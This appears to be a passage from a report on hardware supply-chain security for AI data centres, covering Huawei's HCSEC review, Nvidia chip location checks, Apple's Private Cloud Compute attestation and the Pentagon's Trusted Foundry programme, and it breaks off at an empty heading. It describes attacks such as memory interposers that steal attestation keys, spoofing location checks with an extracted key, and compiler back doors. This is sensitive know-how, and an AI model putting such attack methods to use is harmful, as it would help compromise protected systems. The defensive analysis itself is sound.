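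Huawei and the centre tried to fix four products as a pilot. By mid-2018 they could repeatably build one of them, a device that connects customers' broadband lines to the network. But British operators could not install that version, because it depended on other software versions their networks did not use. At the end of 2018 the centre had still not finished validating the other three. The NCSC and the centre concluded that it would be better to redesign Huawei's build process from scratch.

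The Oversight Board pointed out that linking source code to a binary does not establish the quality or security of either. Even a perfect build would have reproduced any back door that someone had put in the source code.

### Third-party components

Much of the software in Huawei's products came from other suppliers. Many products used an outside company's old operating system, which was about to leave mainstream support although the products would stay in use for much longer. All programs on it shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could give an attacker control of the rest. Huawei paid for extended support, but this did not change the design. Huawei also had its own Linux-based operating system, but the NCSC did not have enough evidence to judge whether it was better.

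The centre found an even clearer example in the software for a 4G base station. One release contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free software library for encrypted connections, drawn from four versions of the library. It also contained 304 partial copies and files that Huawei's programmers had modified. A reviewer who approved one copy would have learned little about the others, and the library's official security fixes might not fit the modified files. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

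An AI server has a similar mix of suppliers. For example, a server maker could show a buyer its own code but might have no right to show AMI's BMC software.

### Why the Board reported poor engineering

Most of the flaws were familiar types, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and careless memory handling. On one circuit board in the base station, the centre counted about 1,200 direct uses of unsafe functions for copying and formatting data, compared with more than 8,400 uses of safe ones. Huawei's own rules had prohibited the unsafe functions, which can write past the end of the memory set aside for them and may let an attacker run code.

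Some code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one. The Oversight Board suspected that developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. That is deceptive, but developers could have done it to satisfy their company's coding rules, without any involvement by the Chinese state.

The NCSC said it did not believe that the defects its engineers had found resulted from Chinese state interference. That judgement is reasonable, because any attacker who discovered such flaws could exploit them, and a state that wanted a back door would normally prefer one its rivals could not use. Still, a skilled programmer can make a deliberate flaw look like a mistake, so reading the code does not reveal whether a flaw was intended.

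The 2019 report did not confirm the absence of back doors in Huawei's equipment, although Huawei (2019) claimed that it did. The engineers could not show that they had read the code that British networks were running, so they could not rule out a back door in it.

The Board nevertheless considered the arrangement a success because it had revealed the problems. The operators also limited the damage a flaw could do by restricting which outsiders could communicate with the equipment. This isolation made up for some of the uncertainty about the software, as it would in an AI facility.

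### The decision to remove Huawei

In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the outer parts of the country's 5G mobile networks but none of the sensitive core. In July it instead barred operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

The government did not say that anyone had found a back door. Its stated reason was a set of American sanctions from May 2020, which cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Huawei would have to use substitutes, so the NCSC advised that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) came out late, partly because analysing the sanctions took time. The government was also under pressure from Washington and from members of its own party.

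The centre's detailed knowledge of existing products was of limited use for judging new ones built from different parts. An AI company that spends years examining one generation of accelerators could have the same problem, since Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two.

### China's suspicions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for Chinese customers, reducing its performance to comply with American export rules. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the chip. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents. According to the press report *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator based its accusation on unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's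 chips could track their own location and be shut down remotely.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August with the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that the chips had any of these and argued that they never should, because hackers could take over any built-in control. He distinguished permanent hardware controls from optional software that customers install knowingly, such as tools for monitoring performance. The post included no design files or test results that a suspicious buyer could check.

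Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to recover the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The best-known one, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The chip is therefore good evidence that built-in controls are hard to get right, but weaker evidence that they help hackers.

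The same month, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to catch companies diverting them to China. Some trackers were in the packaging and some were inside the servers. They were law-enforcement devices and not part of Nvidia's chips. But the difference matters little in practice to a buyer who finds one inside a server, because inspectors of an isolated facility are looking for unexplained transmitters.

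### Disclosed controls and covert back doors

Unlike a covert back door, a disclosed control feature is known to the buyer, who can study it, plan for it or choose another product. The feature could still be harmful, because someone else may control it.

| Mechanism | Does the buyer know? | Who decides on its use | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional Nvidia monitoring software | Yes | The customer | Report location and condition |
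| The same software as a condition of sale | Yes | Nvidia | Report location and condition |
| Location check under a proposed American law | Yes | The American government | Help locate a chip, but not disable it |
| Operating licence for each chip, a separate proposal | Yes | Whoever issues licences | Keep an unlicensed chip from running |
| Trackers hidden in shipments | No | American authorities | Report where the shipment is |
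| The back door that China alleged | No | Not stated | Report location and shut the chip down |

The operating licence is a disclosed feature, but for an isolated facility it could be more dangerous than a hidden tracker. If the licences expired, as commercial software licences do, the issuer could stop the accelerators by refusing to renew their licences. A hidden tracker would have to get its signal out of the building.

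### How a location check works

The most discussed method of verifying a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the version favoured by Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies, using attestation to prove its identity.

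Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = (200,000 km/s × reply time) / 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Suppose a chip that should be near a server in Kuala Lumpur is really in Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away. Its reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer. Ordinary network delays also make it seem farther away, so the timing can only narrow the chip's location to a region.

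The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer in the chip's place.

Nvidia has developed something similar. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes software, optional for customers, that measures communication delays to Nvidia's servers. The company introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025.

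An air-gapped facility cannot take part in such a check, because its accelerators have no connection to a landmark server. Relaying the messages would break the air gap. The owner would need inspectors to visit the building instead, which would give more outsiders access to the racks.

### The arguments over compulsory checks

Supporters of location checks point to smuggling. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Grunewald says smugglers typically set up a shell company in a third country to import the chips legally and relabel them, after which the company disappears. The American export-control office has too few people to follow such trails. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues that location checks would let the government approve more exports because it could see where the chips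 went, and that the checks can protect privacy.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026, however, he told senators that he regretfully believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

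Opponents argue that the checks are unproven and would hurt sales. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urges Congress to keep such measures out of the annual defence bill to protect the AI chip industry. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the proposed law, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could certainly track its chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports his account, and adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

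The security objection is stronger for some mechanisms than for others. A check that only requires the chip to sign a message uses a function that modern accelerators already have, so it adds little for an attacker to exploit. Monitoring software adds more risk because it runs on the customer's servers and sends information outside. An attacker who broke into the system that collects the results would also learn where the world's AI data centres are. Security specialists told TRT World that engineers can build location checks without harming the chip or exposing customers' data, which is plausible for checks that only require a signed message.

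Reber's warning about a single point of failure applies fully to remote shutdown, because anyone who stole the signing key for shutdown commands could disable every connected accelerator at once. Supporters of location checks would do well to keep the two proposals separate.

### The position in December 2026

A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Infobae reports that the bill would accept inspections and sworn statements as well as signals from the chip. It would also require the Commerce Department to study further methods, as the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* explains. Critics fear that those methods could one day include remote shutdown. Foster has already said he will propose compulsory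 operating licences in 2027.

The bill gained support in November 2026 because of a scandal around Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States and suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips. Huang resigned after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. He told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. The allegations were about where Nvidia's chips went and did not include tampering.

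On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery. These customers know about the software, but it is no longer optional in the sense that Reber described in 2025, because they can refuse it only by giving up the chips.

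By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. If it becomes law, the United States could openly require some future chip exports to have the location tracking that China alleged was in the H20.

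The accusation about the H20 remains unproven. China's need for accelerators has sometimes outweighed its distrust. In January 2026 it let three of its largest technology companies buy Nvidia's more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Washington Examiner. By November Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China under its American licences.

### What a seller could offer as proof

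A seller can't directly prove that a product has no back door. It can only offer evidence against particular kinds of back door, and it has to reveal secrets to provide most of that evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves unproved | What the seller risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to source code | Whether reviewers find flaws or suspicious functions | That the product runs this code; that reviewers missed nothing | Copying, and attackers learning of unfixed flaws |
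| Reproducible builds | That the firmware comes from the reviewed source | That the source, the compiler and the hardware are trustworthy | Little beyond the source code, but much engineering work |
| Chip design files | Whether sample chips match the design | That the design itself is clean | A rival learning how to make the chip |
| Tests by an independent laboratory | What a particular version did under test | Later versions, other units and rare triggers | Leaks, or a damaging result |

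Source access favours an attacker who can hide several flaws. Suppose reviewers have a 90% chance of recognising each deliberate flaw, which is generous if the flaws look like ordinary mistakes. If the seller has hidden five, and the chances are independent, the reviewers will miss at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

and one may be all the attacker needs. The seller also has reason to distrust the reviewers. The British centre reported flaws to Huawei and the network operators, but its supervisors belonged to an agency that also breaks into foreign systems. If Nvidia opened a similar centre in China, it would have to worry that Chinese intelligence would keep some of the flaws for its own use.

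Reproducible builds are the easiest evidence for a seller to provide once it has agreed to show its source code. After the first review, they also let a reviewer concentrate on the lines that changed in each update. Their weak point is the compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture how a compiler could insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source code. Two parties using the same altered compiler would get matching binaries, both with the back door. A buyer can guard against this by rebuilding the compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results.

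Neither method covers the silicon. A buyer with the design files could compare sample chips against them itself, as far as chip imaging allows, and a thorough check would also reveal whether the files were false. But Nvidia would have to give the files to a country whose companies want to replace its products, and American export rules might well forbid the transfer.

An independent laboratory could examine the files without passing them on. Both sides would have to trust it, which is difficult when each suspects the other's government. The laboratory would therefore probably need staff from a third country or from both sides. Its certificate would have to name the exact hardware revision and firmware versions. The buyer could then refuse any firmware that the laboratory had not examined, but would wait longer for security fixes.

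## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: checking servers as they are built

Apple avoids part of this problem because it designs both the chips and the servers for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which since 2024 has handled AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. PCC receives requests over the internet, so it is not air-gapped, and Apple built it to protect users' questions rather than model weights. But Apple has publicly explained how it checks each server between the factory and the data centre, and the builder of an isolated facility could copy much of the method.

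### One server from factory to service

Apple assumes that some attackers can get physical access to a server and are skilled enough to defeat part of its hardware protection. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the following process for a new server.

1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
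2. At the data centre, several Apple teams check the server again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
3. Apple issues a certificate for the server's cryptographic keys. The keys depend on an identifier inside the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor within Apple's chip.
4. Apple publishes measurements (digital fingerprints) of all the software that PCC servers run. They go into a public log from which nobody can remove an entry without detection.
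5. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers that have a valid certificate and report software listed in the log.

The factory images give Apple a reference for each server, but they do not help detect changes made before Apple took the images or changes inside a chip.

Ernst & Young's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit of this process, describes the third step in more detail. Apple keeps the certificate authority offline and brings servers to it in batches that can number thousands. Each signing ceremony requires people from three separate Apple teams. Staff first confirm that their software toolkit is an approved version. The toolkit then runs five checks on every server, and a server that fails any of them gets no certificate. Staff can repeat any check by hand. They also confirm that the offline signing devices have issued no certificates outside a ceremony. A corrupt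 employee would therefore need accomplices in two other teams or a way to alter the toolkit unnoticed.

Apple also plans for an altered server that passes every check. Load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, do not know who sent a request, and a relay run by another company hides the sender's internet address. Each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers. Suppose the group has 20 members out of 10,000. One altered server could then read at most

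20 / 10,000 = 0.2%

of all requests, and the attacker could not choose whose. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by a security consultancy, calls this a new idea for machine learning and adds that it limits the harm from leaky hardware. It would do little for a developer who wants to protect weights, because every server that runs the model needs the weights or a share of them.

### What outsiders can check

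| Subject | Check available to outsiders | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the servers | Anyone can examine the published files; users' devices check the log automatically | That the chip measures software correctly |
| Issue of certificates | An outside observer and regular audits | That the checks would expose a skilled alteration |
| Factory inventory and images | No direct check | That Apple recorded and compared everything properly |
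| The chip's circuit | No direct check | Apple's designers, its design tools and its foundry |

Outsiders can check the software well. Apple promised to publish every production version within 90 days, including the start-up firmware in readable form. It gave selected researchers early access, as its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes, and then opened the tools to everyone. The release included a detailed guide and a virtual laboratory where researchers can run PCC software on a Mac, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*.

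Published software can still contain flaws. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, a post on a software company's blog, reports a flaw in darwin-init, the first ordinary program that runs when a PCC server starts. A server running the flawed version would have passed attestation because Apple had approved that version.

Outsiders depend on audits to check the hardware. Every quarter, Apple publishes an audit report covering the previous 12 months, starting with the year to July 2025. Ernst & Young, which also checked the independence of the Huawei centre in Banbury, concluded that Apple's controls over provisioning worked effectively from May 2025 to April 2026. It did not examine physical security at the three companies that rent data-centre space to Apple. Instead, Apple reads those companies' own audit reports once a year. The auditors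 also say that such controls may not stop design flaws in components or persistent, well-equipped attackers, and the report opens with a notice that outside readers may not rely on it. The audits are good evidence that Apple follows its procedure, but they do not test whether the procedure would catch a skilled spy's implant.

### PCC on other companies' hardware

In June 2026 Apple announced that part of PCC would run in Google's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that the servers combine Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, Intel processors and Titan, Google's own security chip. Apple therefore gives up some of the advantage of making its own chips, and for these servers it is in much the same position as any other buyer.

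Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two measures against supply-chain attacks. Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, and it can add entries but not change old ones. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation must also rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who has stolen one vendor's key still needs the other's. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a preview over the summer.

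### Attestation step by step

Both versions of PCC depend on attestation, which lets one computer check another before sending it a secret. The process has four parts.

1. **A key fixed in the chip.** Each chip has a secret key that should never leave it, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key. In Apple devices, the Secure Enclave generates the key and Apple collects the public half during manufacturing. Intel issues certificates for keys that are specific to each processor.
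2. **Measured start-up.** The first code to run is part of the silicon, so nobody can rewrite it later. It computes a fingerprint of the next program before starting it, and that program does the same for the one after. The chip adds each fingerprint to a register that software can extend but not overwrite.
3. **A signed report.** The checking computer sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the contents of the register, so an attacker cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
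4. **Comparison.** The checking computer verifies the signature and the certificate, makes sure that the manufacturer has not revoked the key, and compares the register with the expected value. If everything matches, it can send the secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

The register works as a chain:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next program)

A hash turns data of any length into a short fixed-length number, and changing one bit of the data gives a completely different number. Each value also depends on all the earlier ones, so altering the start-up firmware makes the final value wrong. Malicious firmware can't correct it afterwards because the chip recorded the firmware's hash before the firmware ran.

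The expected values come from the manufacturer or from whoever built the software. Intel's *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023) lists industry standards for this, including DICE for device identity and Reference Integrity Manifests for the expected values.

### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report shows that a chip with a recognised key has reported approved firmware, but not that the chip's circuit is free of back doors. Attestation depends on the signing key not having leaked and on the root of trust measuring and signing correctly, so it cannot test either condition. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the hardware provider must guarantee both.

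Suppose a foundry has added a hardware Trojan to the circuit that multiplies numbers. The firmware is unchanged, so every fingerprint is correct, and the key is genuine because the chip came from the real production line. The chip will pass attestation while the Trojan is inactive. A Trojan in the circuit that measures the firmware would be worse, because it could report the expected fingerprint for any firmware.

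| What has happened | Does attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone installed altered firmware on a genuine chip | Yes, if the chip measures that firmware |
| Someone supplied a counterfeit chip without a valid key | Yes |
| Someone swapped one genuine chip for another | Only if the owner keeps a list of its own chips |
| The manufacturer's stolen signing key approved malicious firmware | Only if the owner accepts specific versions, not everything the manufacturer signed |
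| The approved software has a flaw | No |
| Someone added an implant that changes no measured firmware | No |
| The chip contains a hardware Trojan | No |
| An attacker has extracted the chip's key | No |

An owner can usefully act on the third and fourth rows. Accepting any genuine chip with any signed firmware is convenient for a cloud company with millions of customers, but the owner of an isolated facility knows exactly which machines it bought and which firmware versions it tested, and can refuse all others.

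### Options for a buyer of ordinary servers

A buyer can get a partial equivalent of Apple's factory record by asking the manufacturer for component certificates. NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34, 2022) demonstrates the method. The manufacturer lists a machine's components in a signed file. On delivery, the customer checks where the file came from and compares the list with the parts in the machine. The customer can repeat the comparison while the machine is in use. NIST tried this with laptops, servers and hard drives from companies including Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Seagate, and the NSA contributed one of the tools.

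The comparison would reveal that someone had swapped a network card in transit for one with a different serial number. It would miss a small chip soldered to the original card, because the serial number would still match. It would also miss any implant that does not identify itself to the server. Component certificates therefore complement the photographs and X-rays of a board inspection but do not replace them.

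OpenTitan and Caliptra are designs for roots of trust with public circuit descriptions. Google and several partners launched OpenTitan in 2019 as a complete security chip that a manufacturer can mount on a board. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia presented Caliptra in 2022 as a block to build into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. A separate chip communicates over wires on the board, where an implant could interfere. Building the block into the accelerator avoids those exposed wires.

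Open designs make it harder to hide a back door in the design itself, because independent engineers can look for one. But the published description does not include the layout file, so a buyer usually can't check the finished silicon. An accelerator could also contain an uncompromised root of trust and have a Trojan elsewhere on the chip.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting an open, auditable processor on the accelerator's data path, inside an enclosure that shows signs of tampering or disables the accelerator when someone breaks in. They want inspectors to be able to check compliance with AI agreements without trusting what happens inside the accelerator. They estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to add such hardware to all leading accelerator designs. Developers would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace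 the older chips:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at best

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at worst

Replacing an existing part, such as the network card, would be quicker, but the new part would need its own protected supply chain and might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

Nvidia's accelerators have supported attestation since the H100 generation. Each has a factory key and can sign a report on its firmware. Nvidia runs an online service that checks these reports and supplies software for customers who want to check them themselves. This makes Nvidia's attestation the most practical of these options for an AI facility, but the buyer has to trust Nvidia for the chip, the key and the list of expected values.

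| Option | What the buyer learns | Whom the buyer must trust | Availability for AI servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component certificates | Whether the listed parts are the ones that left the factory | The server manufacturer | On request, from some manufacturers |
| OpenTitan | How the security chip works; which firmware it has measured | The chip's foundry | Depends on the board's designer |
| Caliptra | The same for a block inside a larger chip | The foundry and the designer of the rest of the chip | Only in chips designed to include it |
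| Nvidia attestation | Which accelerator is present and which firmware it reports | Nvidia and its suppliers | In current data-centre accelerators |

An accelerator's report covers only the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that in one common arrangement, the host processor decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them for the accelerator. The host therefore needs its own protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the server's operating system cannot read. Intel's versions are SGX and the newer TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An attacker who breaks the host's protection can read the weights even if the accelerator is secure.

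### Attacks through the memory slots

In 2025 researchers broke all three of these protections with cheap equipment. In the Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail studies, they fitted a small circuit board called an interposer between a server's memory module and its slot.

| Study | Protection attacked | What the researchers gained | Reported cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory | About $50 |
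| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers, with DDR4 memory | The key that signs attestation reports | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | An Intel key that vouches for attestation keys; secrets from AMD systems | Under $1,000 |

The processors encrypt everything they write to memory, but they do so in a predictable way. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The encrypted result depends on three things:

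encrypted data = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same encrypted data appears on the wires twice. An observer who cannot decrypt the data can still see when a value repeats, and TEE.fail's researchers worked out secrets from such patterns. Battering RAM instead made two addresses lead to the same place in memory. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the attack evaded the start-up check for duplicate addresses.

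Adding a value that changes with every write would remove the pattern. Intel's SGX for consumer computers did this, but Intel discontinued that version, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026, because the fix would require a new encryption engine in the processor.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to resist attackers with physical access to the memory. Nvidia, whose accelerators rely on the host's protection, also pointed to physical security as a way to reduce the risk. The replies are consistent with the companies' technical documents. But customers often buy this protection because they do not want to trust the data centre's operators, who can reach the memory slots.

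A stolen attestation key is more serious than a single stolen document because an attacker can use it to sign a report that makes an unprotected machine appear protected. TEE.fail also used forged Intel reports to undermine the protection of Nvidia accelerators. This did not require attacking the accelerator's memory, which sits inside the chip's package and has no slot for an interposer.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed in May 2026 that an attacker can extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software, without physical access. The processor derives its signing keys from this secret. The attack takes over the security processor inside the chip through a flaw in how it decrypts firmware, then exploits weak access controls on the fuses that store the secret. Someone who has the secret could sign a report claiming that a machine has up-to-date firmware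 when it runs an old, vulnerable version.

### Why guards and attestation need each other

Guards, alarms and the two-person rule can stop someone from opening a server and fitting an interposer, but they can't detect an altered file on a flash chip and would not have detected the attack on Milan. Attestation can detect some of what they miss by measuring firmware at every start. It isn't secure against someone who opens the server, so the owner can trust its results only if the room is guarded.

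As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, RAND's 2024 report had already called for the protected environment for weights at SL4 and SL5 to resist physical attacks and run only audited, signed code. The 2025 studies showed that commercial server processors did not meet the requirement for physical resistance, so the building has to provide that protection.

Researchers have since looked for ways to connect the two. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) deals with assurance about the data centre where a protected workload runs. Both approaches require more than a valid signature from a machine that could be anywhere.

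The guarded room protects a server only after it arrives. An attacker who intercepted it in transit and kept it for a day could extract the key, remove the interposer and send the server on with no alteration for an inspector to find. A tamper switch like Apple's might reveal that someone had opened the case. The owner can also make a stolen key less useful by recording which network port each server occupies and preventing anyone from connecting another machine. The thief would then have to get equipment into the building to impersonate the server.

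A repair also gives a technician access to the memory slots, so the facility should inspect and attest a repaired server as if it were new before giving it any keys.

### Attestation inside an air gap

Most of the process works without an outside connection, since the chip's key, the measurements and the signature are all inside the building. The checking computer can be a small, dedicated machine on the isolated network. Staff must import the manufacturer's lists of genuine firmware and revoked keys, as well as certificates and notices that a version has become insecure.

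Large data centres already keep local copies of such information. Many operators restrict their servers' access to the internet, and enclaive's *DCAP attestation framework* describes a caching service that stores Intel's certificates, revocation lists and version data for every machine on the site. The cache normally gets this data from Intel over the internet. In an air-gapped facility, staff have to bring it in on a drive or through an incoming data diode.

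An owner could organise the work as follows.

1. Before a server enters the isolated area, staff read its identifiers and request its certificates from the manufacturer. No information about the server then has to leave the facility later.
2. They inspect the server, attest it for the first time and add its keys to a list of accepted machines.
3. The owner's offline certificate authority signs a certificate for each accepted key, much as Apple's does.
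4. Staff import new revocation lists and firmware values regularly, and the checking computer verifies the manufacturer's signature on each file.

The third step makes the facility less dependent on the manufacturer's certificates. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, allows any organisation that runs its own key infrastructure to issue identity certificates. The owner's certificate shows that this particular chip passed the owner's inspection, although it does not make the chip more trustworthy.

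An Intel processor's certified key depends partly on the version of its security-critical components, so a firmware update can require a new certificate. Staff should import the new certificate before they install the update, or the server may fail attestation when it restarts.

Revocation lists can arrive much faster than software patches because they are small and need little testing. If the facility receives a list through a diode each day, it will continue to accept a newly revoked key for half a day on average, plus any delay before the manufacturer publishes the list. The facility also needs a reliable clock, since an attacker who turned it back could make an expired list look current.

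The owner must decide in advance what happens when a file is out of date. Strict rules can shut down healthy servers because a courier was late, while lenient ones can leave a stolen key in use for months. Microsoft's *Trusted Hardware Identity Management* explains that adopting Intel's newest data immediately would make attestation fail for cloud customers with older software and could cause outages. Microsoft's own attestation service therefore ignores the date by which the data should have been replaced. An isolated facility could let servers already running finish their work, but give no keys to a new or repaired server until the current list arrives.

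## Trusted factories and the rules for buying secure AI hardware

Even with attestation, board inspection and chip imaging, an owner still has to trust the factory that made the chips. Since 2004 the American military has tried to buy its most sensitive chips from factories it has reason to trust, and its record shows what an AI company could expect from the same approach.

### The Trusted Foundry programme

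The Pentagon began the Trusted Foundry programme with an annual contract that gave government agencies access to IBM's leading-edge chip production. It later accredited other suppliers, 64 in all by August 2014, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from the GAO, the government's audit office. IBM was still the only supplier with leading-edge technology that met the Pentagon's needs.

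To get accreditation, a supplier needs security clearances for its site and staff. According to the Trusted Access Program Office's *Trusted Supplier Program*, a supplier must also keep a chain of custody for every chip, prevent tampering and protect the design from reverse engineering. Suppliers also log materials and people and monitor them by line of sight, according to slides from NDIA, a defence industry association. Companies can get accreditation for design, mask making, packaging and testing as well as manufacture.

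The requirement that Pentagon buyers use these suppliers covers only chips designed or made specially for the military. At a National Academies meeting, one participant pointed out that the policy leaves out off-the-shelf parts, which make up most of the electronics in critical military systems. Nvidia accelerators are off-the-shelf parts, so the Pentagon can buy them even if no accredited factory helped make them.

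IBM announced in October 2014 that it would transfer its chip business to GlobalFoundries, an American-based company with foreign owners, and completed the transfer in July 2015. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, according to *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). The Pentagon could do little about the transfer because it buys small numbers of unusual chips and wants them for decades. GAO found that the Pentagon's requirements had very little influence on the commercial market.

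The programme then fell behind. Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that the programme's one advanced factory could make nothing finer than 32 nm, and that the Pentagon hoped to have leading-edge processes from several factories by 2019. GlobalFoundries got accreditation for its 12 nm process only in March 2023, when the best commercial factories were already making 3 nm chips. Coleman found no plan to accredit anything more advanced than 12 nm.

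### From trusting people to trusting data

The Pentagon's alternative, which it called quantifiable assurance, was to buy from ordinary commercial factories and look for tampering in their production records. A modern factory automatically records how each batch of wafers, the discs of silicon that it later cuts into chips, moves through production. An independent analyst could check these records for a batch that the factory treated differently from the others, or for an unexplained delay that might have given someone time to tamper. A surplus of finished wafers might mean someone was making extra copies of the design.

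False alarms would be a problem here too. If 100 batches each go through 1,000 steps and one step in a thousand looks odd for innocent reasons, the analyst has 100 alarms to explain:

100 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 100

An attacker who works within the normal time for a step, or who alters the records, might not set off any alarm.

Officials originally planned to replace the Trusted Foundry's rules, which they called outdated. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the officials had missed the January 2021 deadline for the new standards. The NSA had also declined to help lead the work because it could not increase its capability as quickly as the officials required.

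In 2023 Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, reported on a review by 27 experts from government, industry and universities. They concluded that the Pentagon needed both factory accreditation and production data, but that "quantifiable assurance" was the wrong name for the data-based method because nobody can put a number on assurance. Accreditation relies on trusting people and mainly keeps secrets from leaking. Production data can give some evidence that nobody has altered the chip, but only if the factory agrees to hand it over. The panel thought production data would add little in old factories with no automation, and that clearances would add cost but little security in the newest ones.

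The panel also rated mask making and wafer manufacture as the least vulnerable stages for the most advanced chips, because changing anything there without detection would be extremely difficult. It rated design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration as the most vulnerable, and said the Pentagon had done little to protect them. Under the Trusted Access Program Office's *Foundry Flow*, for example, the customer is responsible for the design, hands over a finished layout and typically gets back untested silicon. The ranking is expert judgement, and the panel may overestimate a factory's ability to detect alterations as small as the swaps that Dorschel and colleagues studied.

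### The programme in 2026

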